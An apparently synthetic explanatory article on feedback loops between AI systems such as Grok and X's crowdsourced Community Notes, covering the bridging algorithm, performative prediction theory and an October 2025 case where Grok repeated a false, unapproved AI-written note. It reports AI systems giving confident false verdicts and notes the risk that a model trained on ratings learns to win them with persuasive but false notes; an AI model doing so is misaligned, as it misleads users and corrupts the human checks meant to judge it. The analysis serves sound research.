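# Feedback Loops Between AI Answers and Crowdsourced Verification

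## How crowdsourced fact-checking works and where AI enters it

In crowdsourced verification, volunteers write, rate or edit statements about whether content is accurate. The best-known example is Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter) whose contributors add short corrections to misleading posts. It began in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch, and for more than four years people wrote all of its notes.

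AI systems are now involved in the program in two ways. X's chatbot, Grok, answers users who ask it in public whether a post is true, and it can draw on what other users have written. Separate AI programs write notes, which volunteers then rate. The crowd's work therefore informs the AI's answers, and the AI's output changes what the crowd sees, checks and votes on next. This feedback loop raises the question of how well a crowd's verdict can measure an AI system's accuracy once that system has helped shape the verdict.

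### From request to status

An X user who doubts a post can press the "Request a Community Note" button. Contributors with a strong record, whom X calls top writers, can see these requests, but any contributor who has earned the right to write notes may propose one on any post. New contributors must first rate other people's notes, and they earn that right once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes.

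A proposed note is visible only to other contributors at this stage. They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can tick reasons such as poor sourcing or biased language. An algorithm, whose code and data X publishes, then turns the ratings into one of three statuses. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe them from the inside, as staff of the program:

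- **Currently Rated Helpful** (Helpful status, for short): everyone on X sees the note under the post.
- **Currently Rated Not Helpful:** raters have agreed that the note is no good, and the public never sees it.
- **Needs More Ratings:** raters have reached no consensus either way.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X recalculates scores every hour, holds a newly successful note back for a short preview period before showing it, and lets a note's status change until two weeks after the note's creation, when the status locks.

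Most notes stay in the third category, Needs More Ratings. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites an analysis of X covering January 2021 to January 2025 in its March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. In that analysis, 87.7% of proposed notes remained in this category and 8.3% were published, on average 26 hours after the post.

### The bridging formula

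Birdwatch at first published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were Helpful, so a group of like-minded raters could get a note published on their own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this supermajority rule with a bridging algorithm, which approves a note only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Meta explains the idea with three imaginary sports fans. Alex and Harshita have always rated notes on football videos alike, and Maria has always rated them the opposite way, so if all three like a new note, Maria's rating is the most informative.

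The algorithm puts this into numbers by trying to predict every rating on the platform:

**predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)**

Ratings count as 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. The terms have these meanings:

- The *overall mean* is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- The *rater intercept* is one person's leniency compared with everyone else's.
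- The *rater factor* and *note factor* are positions on a line of viewpoints. If rater and note sit on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. If they sit on opposite sides, it falls.
- The *note intercept* is the helpfulness left over once leniency and viewpoint have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The algorithm estimates all of these values together from the ratings alone, without data on who is on the left or the right. It minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts (0.15) as on factors (0.03). Wojcik and colleagues chose that imbalance so that the fit would explain as much as possible by viewpoint before attributing ratings to a note's general helpfulness.

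The main scorer currently gives a note Helpful status if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set the cutoff for Not Helpful status at an intercept of −0.08 or lower, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses it in its replication.

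To illustrate the effect, suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater has average leniency (a rater intercept of zero), and each sits at either −1 or +1 on the line. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

| | One camp's favorite | Moderately liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −1 | 17, all Helpful | 10: 7 Helpful, 2 Somewhat, 1 Not |
| Raters at +1 | 3, all Not Helpful | 10: 7 Helpful, 2 Somewhat, 1 Not |
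| Average rating | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Note factor | −0.53 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Result | Needs More Ratings | Helpful, if it meets the further conditions |

At 85% Helpful, the first note has the higher average and would have passed the old supermajority rule. But raters' viewpoints explain nearly all of its support. Without the penalty, a note intercept of 0.30 and a note factor of −0.50 would reproduce every vote exactly, giving 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents. That intercept is already below 0.40, and the penalty lowers it further.

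For the second note the two camps vote alike, so the factor has nothing to explain and a surplus of 0.6 over the overall mean goes to the intercept. The penalty shrinks this too. Laprevotte calculates that it acts like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness attached to every note, so the score is 0.6 × 20 / (20 + 8.97), or 0.41. (The table uses the same estimate throughout, with a fifth of that weight on the factor.)

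Because of this shrinkage, a note needs enough ratings as well as favorable ones. With ten ratings in the same proportions, the second note would score only 0.32 and remain pending. Under the example's assumptions, eight unanimous Helpful ratings give 0.38, which is too low, while ten give 0.42, which is enough. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' report that a note effectively needs about 10 ratings to reach Helpful status and about 5 to reach Not Helpful.

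A status of Needs More Ratings can therefore mean either that raters disagree or that few people have rated the note. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than 10 ratings. Laprevotte examined roughly 530,000 notes with this status that met every condition of the main scorer except the one on the intercept. About a third of them would have passed if further raters had voted like the earlier ones. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day. People and AI systems that treat the status as a judgment on the note will often be wrong.

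The formula also accounts for only one line of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and found at least two. The first is left against right. The second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, is largely independent of the first. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those furthest out on it. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but a note can unite left and right and still go unpublished.

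Besides this formula, X runs models for particular topics and groups of raters, and in November 2025 it added a second scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's imperfect reconstruction of the main scorer, only about 59% of the notes that X published met both the intercept and the factor conditions.

### Accuracy and effect

Notes that reach the public appear to be mostly accurate, and they slow the spread of the posts they correct, though usually late. The most-cited accuracy figure covers only notes on COVID-19 and vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues, in a 2024 JAMA study summarized by Miller and colleagues, found 97% of the notes they examined entirely accurate. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement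 With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023. It compared each post that received a public note with a weighted blend of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, matched on engagement up to the time the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by 45.7%, but reduced reposts over the whole life of the post by only 11.4%, because most of the sharing had already happened. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues put the average reduction in spread at 62%. Many good notes have no effect because users never see them. The Oversight Board cites a finding that this happened for 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note.

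Slowness and thin coverage were the main arguments for bringing in AI.

### How AI came in

Grok was the first AI tool to enter this process, in March 2025, when X began letting users tag the chatbot in public replies. Someone who types "@grok is this true?" under a post gets an answer that other readers of the thread can see. Contributors don't vote on the answer, and users don't have to wait a day for it.

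AI entered the notes themselves a few months later. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., June 2025), written partly by X staff, proposed that language models write notes alongside people while only people rate them. It argued that trust in a note depends much more on who evaluates it than on who writes it. It also proposed training the models on the crowd's ratings, a method it called reinforcement learning from community feedback. The paper warned that a model that learns to win ratings might write persuasive but false notes, human writers might lose interest, notes might converge on one bland style, and raters might have too many notes to rate.

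X announced its program for AI note writers in July 2025. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Is Turning Community Notes Over to AI* reported that outside developers could submit AI agents, which would write practice notes out of public view before X let them write real ones. The program admitted its first AI note writer on September 2, 2025. AI note writers can only propose notes. Human contributors rate those notes, and the algorithm that scores human-written notes scores them too. X also runs its own AI note writer, the Community Writer, which by June 2026 was producing about half of the notes shown to the public.

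In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises the text in response. Ratings therefore influence how a note is worded as well as whether it is shown.

### Other platforms

Meta has gone furthest in copying the system. In January 2025 it announced it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's open-source algorithm as a base. A note's life cycle is similar to that on X. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page last updated in September 2026, a note can be up to 500 characters long and must include a link, a contributor's votes start to count after 10 ratings, and a published note's status locks after two weeks. The feature is live only in the United States, but tests are beginning in 16 Latin American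 countries. Meta's publication rate was about 6% of notes as of September 2025, even lower than X's.

YouTube has tested notes on videos since 2024, and TikTok introduced a version named Footnotes in 2025.

X admits AI note writers, but Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to. Meta's contributors may use AI to help draft a note, but a person has to submit it and counts as its author. AI text can therefore still reach Meta's raters, without a label that would let researchers count it. X identifies AI-written notes to raters and publishes its data, so nearly all the evidence on the feedback loop comes from X.

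### The links of the loop

The loop is a sequence of six links. X has built the first four into its products. The last two depend on how people react, and only measurement can show whether they hold.

1. **The AI reads crowd signals.** These are anything volunteers produce that a machine can read: requests, notes, ratings, edits and votes. An AI answer may draw on them, including on notes that raters never approved.
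2. **Questions put to the AI steer what the crowd checks.** X treats a public "is this true?" addressed to Grok as a hint that a post may need a note, and passes such posts to AI note writers.
3. **The AI writes notes.** Its proposals take their place in the same pool as human ones and compete for the same raters' time.
4. **Ratings train the AI.** The Community Writer includes a version of Grok that X has trained on data about which notes people found helpful.
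5. **The AI's answers may sway raters.** A contributor who has just read Grok's reply under a post may judge a note on that post differently.
6. **Volunteers may contribute less.** Someone who finds an AI answer or an AI note already in place has less reason to write one, and fewer human notes would leave the AI with less independent material to read at the first link.

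## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcome they predict. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it.

Machine learning normally assumes that a model has no effect on the data it learns from. In Community Notes, that assumption fails whenever raters read an AI's answer before they vote and the AI then learns from their votes. The theory describes where such a loop settles and how far that point can be from what the crowd would have decided without the AI.

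### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the modern framework. In it, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary machine learning the examples come from a fixed distribution, D, but in this framework they come from D(θ), the distribution that results once people have reacted to the model. The *distribution map* is the function that takes each θ to D(θ). For crowdsourced verification, θ is the current version of the AI, and D(θ) is the mix of notes and ratings that the crowd produces while that version is in use.

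A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on an example z. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is a common choice. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

**PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)**

Because θ appears twice in this formula, "the best model" can mean two things. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, counting both its accuracy and its effect on the data. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, with those data held fixed, so retraining on them gives the same model.

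Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the published forecast is a neutral 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, since publishing it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. The optimal forecast under squared loss is about 83%. The coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average loss is slightly lower because tosses are easier to predict when the chance of heads is further from 50%. Both forecasts are above the 70% chance of heads under a neutral forecast. The same logic can reward an AI for moving a crowd's opinion, which becomes a practical concern once the crowd's ratings are used to train the AI.

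### When retraining converges

Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model to them and deploy that. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

**ε < γ/β**

The three constants have these meanings:

- *ε, the sensitivity,* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The shift is the "earth mover's distance" between the old and new distributions, meaning the least work it takes to reshape one into the other.
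- *γ, the strong convexity of the loss,* is how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A high γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.
- *β, the smoothness of the loss,* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, that are each retrained on the data they produce. The two sets of data differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. By smoothness, the slopes of the two average losses then differ by at most βε times that distance. At the retrained version of θ′, the slope of the loss on its own training data is zero (leaving aside limits on the parameters), so the slope of the other loss is at most βε times the distance. Under strong convexity, a point's distance from the minimum is at most its slope divided by γ, so the two retrained models are at most βε/γ times as far apart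 as the originals. If that factor is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that they all converge on exactly one point.

With squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. For a forecast of crowd approval, the loop settles if approval moves by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. This ratio is the *feedback strength*.

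Perdomo and colleagues also showed that every assumption is necessary. Without strong convexity, for example, retraining can alternate between two extreme models forever, however weak the feedback. Once ε reaches γ/β, the loop can fail to settle even with a well-behaved loss, although it may still settle, and a stable point may still exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026) report in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that finding a stable point beyond this limit can be PPAD-hard, which puts it among fixed-point problems with no known efficient general method.

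Three simple cases show what these possibilities mean for a crowd of raters. In each, q is the share of raters who would approve a note without any AI involved.

### A verdict that confirms itself

Suppose q, the share of raters who would find the note helpful without seeing a verdict, is 45%. An AI then publishes a verdict on whether most raters will find the note helpful, and this shifts approval 15 points toward the verdict. A verdict of "helpful" raises approval to 60%, and a verdict of "not helpful" lowers it to 30%, so either verdict turns out to be correct.

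The loop has two stable points here, and the AI's first guess determines which one it reaches. At either point, someone who checked the AI's verdicts against the crowd's majority would find no errors and no reason to retrain the AI, even though one of the two verdicts is the opposite of what the crowd would have decided on its own. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it wouldn't include the ratings that would have followed the other verdict.

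Either verdict confirms itself whenever q is within 15 points of 50%, so closely contested notes are the most susceptible. The same effect can occur with thresholds other than a simple majority. On X, the cutoff for Helpful status is 0.40. If a note would score 0.35 without the AI's influence, and that influence could move the score by 0.1 in either direction, the AI's opinion would determine whether the note was rated Helpful.

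### A verdict that defeats itself

If raters instead distrust the AI and move against its verdict by the same 15 points, "helpful" lowers approval to 30% and "not helpful" raises it to 60%, so each verdict proves wrong. A model retrained on the latest ratings switches to the opposite verdict, which also fails, and the loop oscillates. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Repeated retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

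Economists worried about self-defeating forecasts long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast can still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with market prices, and Simon's paper dealt with election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) reconstructs their shared argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that a correct forecast exists if R is continuous and the variables are bounded. For a percentage, the graph of R is a curve from the left edge of a square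 to the right edge. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, where R(P) = P.

The oscillating AI fails this condition because its verdict has only two values, and approval jumps between them. Suppose it published a percentage instead, and raters pushed back in proportion, so that approval was 60% minus 0.3 times the forecast. A forecast of about 46% would then come true. Repeated retraining would also approach this value. Starting from 0%, the successive forecasts would be 60%, 42%, 47.4% and 45.8%.

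But a correct forecast can exist even if retraining never reaches it. If pushback from raters lowered approval by 1.2 points for every point added to the forecast, and a forecast of 50% led to 45% approval, the correct forecast would be about 48%. Retraining from 50% would produce successive forecasts of 45%, 51%, 43.8% and 52.4%, with each swing a fifth larger than the last. The 1954 results establish that a correct forecast exists, while the 2020 theorem gives a condition under which retraining reaches it.

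The older argument has other limits. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know R in full, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended their question to an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Exact forecasts can also be impossible in a small crowd. Ten raters who each vote yes or no can only produce approval in steps of ten points, so a forecast of 46% can be right on average but never exactly.

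Randomization offers a way around jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find randomized forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react, as long as the outcomes are bounded. Suppose raters treat any forecast of 50% or more as an endorsement and push back against it, so that publishing 51% leads to 30% approval and publishing 49% leads to 60%. If an AI published 51% about a third of the time and 49% otherwise, its average forecast and the average approval would both be just under 50%. An auditor who grouped these similar forecasts together would find them well calibrated.

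Forecasts that always hover around 50% would also be nearly worthless, since they give almost no information about how anyone will vote. Perdomo proved more generally that a forecaster can pass every calibration test that treats nearby forecasts alike and still have close to the worst performative risk available. This result is relevant to judging an AI by how well its forecasts match a crowd it influences.

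### An error that builds up

In the third case the crowd follows the AI only partway. If the AI forecasts that a share p of raters will approve, the share who do is

**(1 − b)q + bp**

where b is the feedback strength. At b = 0 raters ignore the AI, and at b = 1 they copy it. Suppose each retraining sets the next forecast to the crowd's latest share plus an error e, perhaps because the training data overrepresent one kind of rater. The forecast stops moving when p = (1 − b)q + bp + e, which gives

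**p = q + e/(1 − b)**

With b = 0.8, an error of 2 points therefore grows to 10. The first retraining adds 2 points to the forecast. The crowd shifts by 80% of that, which adds another 1.6 points in the next round, then 1.28, and the series 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + … sums to 10. Most of the error builds up early, and the forecast is already 8.9 points too high after ten rounds.

The crowd's votes shift too. If q is 45%, the forecast settles at 55% and the crowd's approval at 53%, so a note that most raters would have rejected now has majority approval. Compared with the actual votes, the AI's forecast looks only 2 points off.

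| Feedback strength b | Forecast's distance from q | Crowd's distance from q | Error that a comparison with the crowd reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 0 | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 2 |

The last column never changes, so agreement between the AI and the crowd doesn't show how strong the feedback is. At b = 1, the forecast keeps climbing by 2 points every round until it reaches 100%.

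With e = 0 and b below 1, the forecast returns to q from any starting point, so feedback does no lasting harm. The loop is still only as accurate as the crowd, because q is what raters think unaided, and they can be wrong about the facts.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes a general version of this model, in which outcomes combine a "stable signal" that the predictor can't influence with the predictor's own effect. One of its results is that feedback strength can be measured from two consecutive retrainings by dividing the second change in the forecast by the first. In the example, the forecast rises from 45% to 47% and then to 48.6%, so the feedback strength is 1.6/2, or 0.8.

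The method recovers b but not the error. By Hardt's formula, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the AI would be 11 points, of which 9 are the crowd's own view (0.2 × 45) and 2 are the error. The two can't be separated using the forecasts alone, and treating all 11 points as the crowd's view gives 55% again. Separating them requires ratings that the AI hasn't influenced, which a holdout provides.

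Hardt is more optimistic than most about strong feedback. He shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when b is above 1. In his basic model, the result preserves the ranking of items by their stable signal, but not their absolute values. That would be enough for a system that only sorted notes from best to worst, but Community Notes also has to decide whether each note clears a fixed cutoff, which depends on its absolute value. The ranking is also safe only if feedback is about equally strong for every item. When Hardt lets feedback vary, the stable point scales some items' values more than others. For example, if raters defer to an AI more on vaccines than on football, vaccine notes could move up or down the ranking for that reason alone.

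### Memory, unexposed raters and several AIs

The original framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But a rater's trust in an AI depends on what the AI got right or wrong last month. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) accounts for this kind of history by letting the population's response depend on its current state as well as on the model. In the notation of *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the next distribution is T(Dₜ, h), where Dₜ is the current distribution and h is the deployed predictor. Brown and colleagues found conditions under which retraining still converges. They also studied groups that gain information and resources at different speeds, and so can respond to a new model more or less quickly.

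The AI's influence is harder to measure when the crowd has memory and responds gradually. Suppose that in each round the crowd moves only a tenth of the way toward its eventual response. If b is 0.8 in the long run, a one-point change in the forecast moves approval by 0.08 points at first. The loop would still end up 10 points from q, but the AI would appear to have hardly any influence in an experiment lasting one round.

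Some raters never see the AI's output, and this weakens the loop. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from a source that the model doesn't affect. The condition for convergence then loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so if half the data come from outside, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. In the third case, if half the raters never encountered the AI, effective feedback strength would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the eventual error from 10 points to 3.3. Lee and Zrnic also allow the outside source to change over time, as the news does, which moves the stable point. Their results show that retraining can keep up with gradual change but may do badly when the outside source shifts quickly.

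Several AIs acting on the same crowd strengthen the loop. Suppose two of them each have a feedback strength of 0.4 and each adds a 2-point error in the same direction. Either one alone would settle 3.3 points above q. Together they would settle 10 points above it, because each also learns from ratings that the other has pushed up. An operator who tested only its own AI would find a strength of 0.4 and underestimate the problem. If the errors had opposite signs, their effects on the crowd would cancel and approval would stay at q. The size of the problem therefore depends on whether the AIs make the same mistakes. There is some reason to expect this on X, where Grok both answers users' questions and forms part of the Community Writer.

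A related concept, *performative power*, is how far a firm can move a population through its predictions. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, firms with a lot of this power can steer people toward outcomes that are more profitable for them. Feedback strength is how much the crowd responds to each unit of change in the firm's output, so power also depends on how far the firm can vary that output. With b = 0.8, an operator able to shift its forecasts by 10 points could shift approval by 8. X has more than one way to exert this power, because it runs the chatbot, the largest AI note writer and the algorithm that scores the notes.

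### Language models that learn from their own influence

Research from 2025 and 2026 applies similar ideas to language models trained partly on text or preferences that earlier models shaped. In the simplest setting, which Hardt analyzes, each round's training text is a mixture of fresh human writing and output from the latest model. If the fresh share is 10%, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by 10% per round and halves about every seven rounds. Developers often keep all their old data, which makes the gap shrink far more slowly. With the same 10% share in each new batch, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the model has already been through.

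In this model, a small amount of human data helps a lot if it is independent and training fits it perfectly. Neither condition is guaranteed for Community Notes. A note that someone writes after reading Grok's answer is new human data, but it may repeat Grok's mistake.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which people's preferences change too. In each round, an AI generates several candidates and a user picks one, usually one close to their current preferences. The next version of the AI trains on the picks, and users' preferences then drift toward what that version typically produces. When all the training data come from this process, an output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others, and users' preferences converge on it. Which output this is depends on where the loop began, as with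 the self-confirming verdict. If developers mix in enough reference data from outside the loop, it reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point. Experiments with image generators and with GPT-2, a small language model, supported the analysis.

In Community Notes, the candidates correspond to AI-written notes, the picks to ratings, and the reference data to notes that people write independently. Fewer human notes would then mean a weaker anchor. The analogy is loose because raters are supposed to judge accuracy and sourcing, while the users in this model choose only by taste. A single equilibrium is also not necessarily a good one, because it depends on the reference data. Wei and colleagues mention earlier work on several interacting models, where even well-meant curation could backfire.

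The most pessimistic result comes from Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, people each estimate an unknown quantity from private, noisy measurements. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. People treat the report as independent evidence even though it already contains their earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from the inflated beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

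The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: how many people there are, how much the AI trusts each person, and how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief full weight. Everyone arrives at the truth if the product is below 1, but the group is certain to become confident in a false answer if it is above 1. In that case, recycled opinions gain weight exponentially while fresh measurements add up at a steady rate, so chance errors made early on outweigh later evidence. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when trust in each direction is just over 0.1.

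That low threshold assumes that nobody ever corrects for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge independent of its users also counteract the feedback. In their simulations, 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, and the group's views converged. This shows that the mechanism can work among language models instructed to trust an authority, but not that it works in people.

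In WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models, the diversity of concepts in users' messages fell abruptly after some new versions were released and stayed lower. In other cases, diversity rose over time. The drops are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one, because a new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what for.

If Grok got a claim from a proposed note, a rater who reads the note, sees Grok make the same claim and treats Grok as a second source is double counting in this sense.

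### Where real crowds depart from the theory

Community Notes conflicts most clearly with the 2020 theorem's smoothness assumption, which requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice" because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold, as doctors do when they treat patients above a certain risk. Community Notes also has many thresholds. A chatbot's answer may flip from "true" to "false," and a note can gain Helpful status when its score rises from 0.39 to 0.40.

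Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to randomize among several models. They prove that a stable mixture always exists for a convex loss, however people react, and that a developer can find one after a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This is practical for a small model but impractical for a language model with billions of parameters on a platform that, in their example, might deploy a new model a few dozen times a year. Randomizing would also mean giving users different answers to the same factual question.

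A chatbot also doesn't give everyone the same forecast. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that the chatbot's stance moved steadily closer to the user's in the conversations it examined. A skeptic and a believer who ask about the same post may get different answers, and if they do, no single value of p describes what the crowd has been told. Grok's public replies fit the theory better, since everyone in the thread can read them.

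The raters may also be unrepresentative of the public. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prediction's effect on the people in the sample from its effect on the wider population. In the paper's worst case, the sample fulfills the predictions while the population negates them. For instance, contributors who rate an AI's notes every day might come to agree with it while ordinary readers grow more suspicious of it. Detecting this would require a survey of readers, because the ratings would still look reassuring.

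Missing data are a further problem. Hardt's convergence results hold even if the AI changes how often each kind of item appears, as long as every kind keeps appearing. On X, AI can influence which posts get notes. If a topic stops attracting ratings, errors on that topic no longer get corrected.

Finally, the three cases count simple approval, whereas X uses a bridging algorithm, which makes some kinds of influence harmless. Suppose an AI's endorsement raises approval by 15 points in one political camp and lowers it by 15 in the other. The note's viewpoint factor in the formula for predicted ratings absorbs this split, so the note's score hardly changes if each camp has the same number of raters. If the endorsement instead raises approval by 15 points in both camps, the algorithm treats the increase as broad agreement, and the score rises. The algorithm can therefore filter out an AI's influence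 when the camps disagree about the AI, but not when both trust it.

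## When an AI answer treats an unapproved note as a verdict

In October 2025, Grok repeatedly told X users that television footage of a protest in Boston was eight years old. The footage was genuine and had aired that weekend. Grok appears to have taken the claim from a proposed Community Note that another AI program had written and raters never approved. The loop failed at its first link, where an AI answer draws on material from Community Notes.

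### The "No Kings" footage

On Saturday, October 18, 2025, crowds across the United States protested against President Trump under the slogan "No Kings." Organizers estimated that 125,000 people attended in Boston. All times below are in Boston time, and two of them come from X's ID numbers, which encode when an item was created.

- **Saturday, 11:35 a.m.** MSNBC showed an aerial view of the crowd on Boston Common. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, confirmed the time with a television monitoring service.
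- **Saturday, hour unknown.** An AI note writer proposed a note on a post containing the clip. Thompson, in *Fact Check* (2025), an article for the site Lead Stories, reproduced the text, which began: "This video is from a 2017 Boston protest, not today's No Kings rally." The word "today's" suggests that the program wrote it on Saturday.
- **Saturday, 9:59 p.m.** A contributor proposed a note with links to similar video from the same day's rally, which Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) preserves. It reads like a reply to the 2017 claim, although it is unclear which post it concerned.
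- **Sunday, 10:15 a.m.** An account named ThePatriotOasis accused MSNBC of "the biggest FRAUD in American history." A screenshot of the AI-written note filled one corner of its video.
- **Sunday, about 12:15 p.m.** Suzanne Downing, a commentator in Alaska, repeated the accusation in a Facebook video. Cole, in *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie*, gives the time as 8:14 a.m., presumably Alaska time.
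- **Sunday, hours unknown.** Senator Ted Cruz reposted the clip from Senator Elizabeth Warren's account and accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017." Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, wrote on X that Grok was wrong, in a post that Primetimer's *Did MSNBC use 2017 Boston No Kings protest image?* quotes.
- **Monday, 6:16 a.m.** BBC Verify published its main report. By then Grok had corrected its claim.
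- **Tuesday.** PolitiFact added to its own article that Cruz's post was no longer on his account.

The time of Grok's first false reply is missing from the published accounts, and it matters for working out what caused what.

The note was wrong. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra reported in BBC Verify's live coverage that reverse image searches on several frames of the clip found no copy from before the rally. The signs, tent and stage also matched those in local news footage. Thompson compared the clip with video from August 2017, when counter-protesters gathered around a bandstand in a different part of the Common.

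The note included three links, one to a Wikipedia page evidently about the 2017 rally. Copeland and colleagues described all three as being about protests in 2017, but the Reuters URL that Thompson transcribed appears to be for a story on No Kings. Either way, the links could show that Boston had a big protest in 2017, but not that this clip came from it. A rater who checked only whether the sources were real and reputable could have missed the problem.

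### What the evidence shows about Grok's source

Copeland and colleagues wrote that Grok's claim "appears to have been sourced from" the proposed note. They asked xAI, which makes Grok, for an explanation, but their live page closed that evening without one. PolitiFact also hedged, writing that Grok "might have contributed" to the misinformation, though it reported that some of Grok's replies repeated the note's claim.

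According to *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025), from the small debunking site That's Nonsense, Grok cited a "community note" and "multiple fact-checks" as evidence. The note must have existed before a reply could cite it, so Grok probably used it in at least some of its answers. This would fit an earlier reply, from June 2025 and reproduced by the AI Incident Database, in which Grok correctly said that a photo of bricks had nothing to do with protests in Los Angeles, "as confirmed by community notes" and by professional fact-checkers.

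Grok might have made the mistake without the note. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) found that both Grok and ChatGPT had wrongly dated new photos of National Guard troops to 2021. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) reported that Grok claimed in September that new police footage of a London crowd was from 2020. Neither error is known to have involved a proposed note. Old protest footage often circulates as new, so a model that can't date a video might plausibly guess that it is years old.

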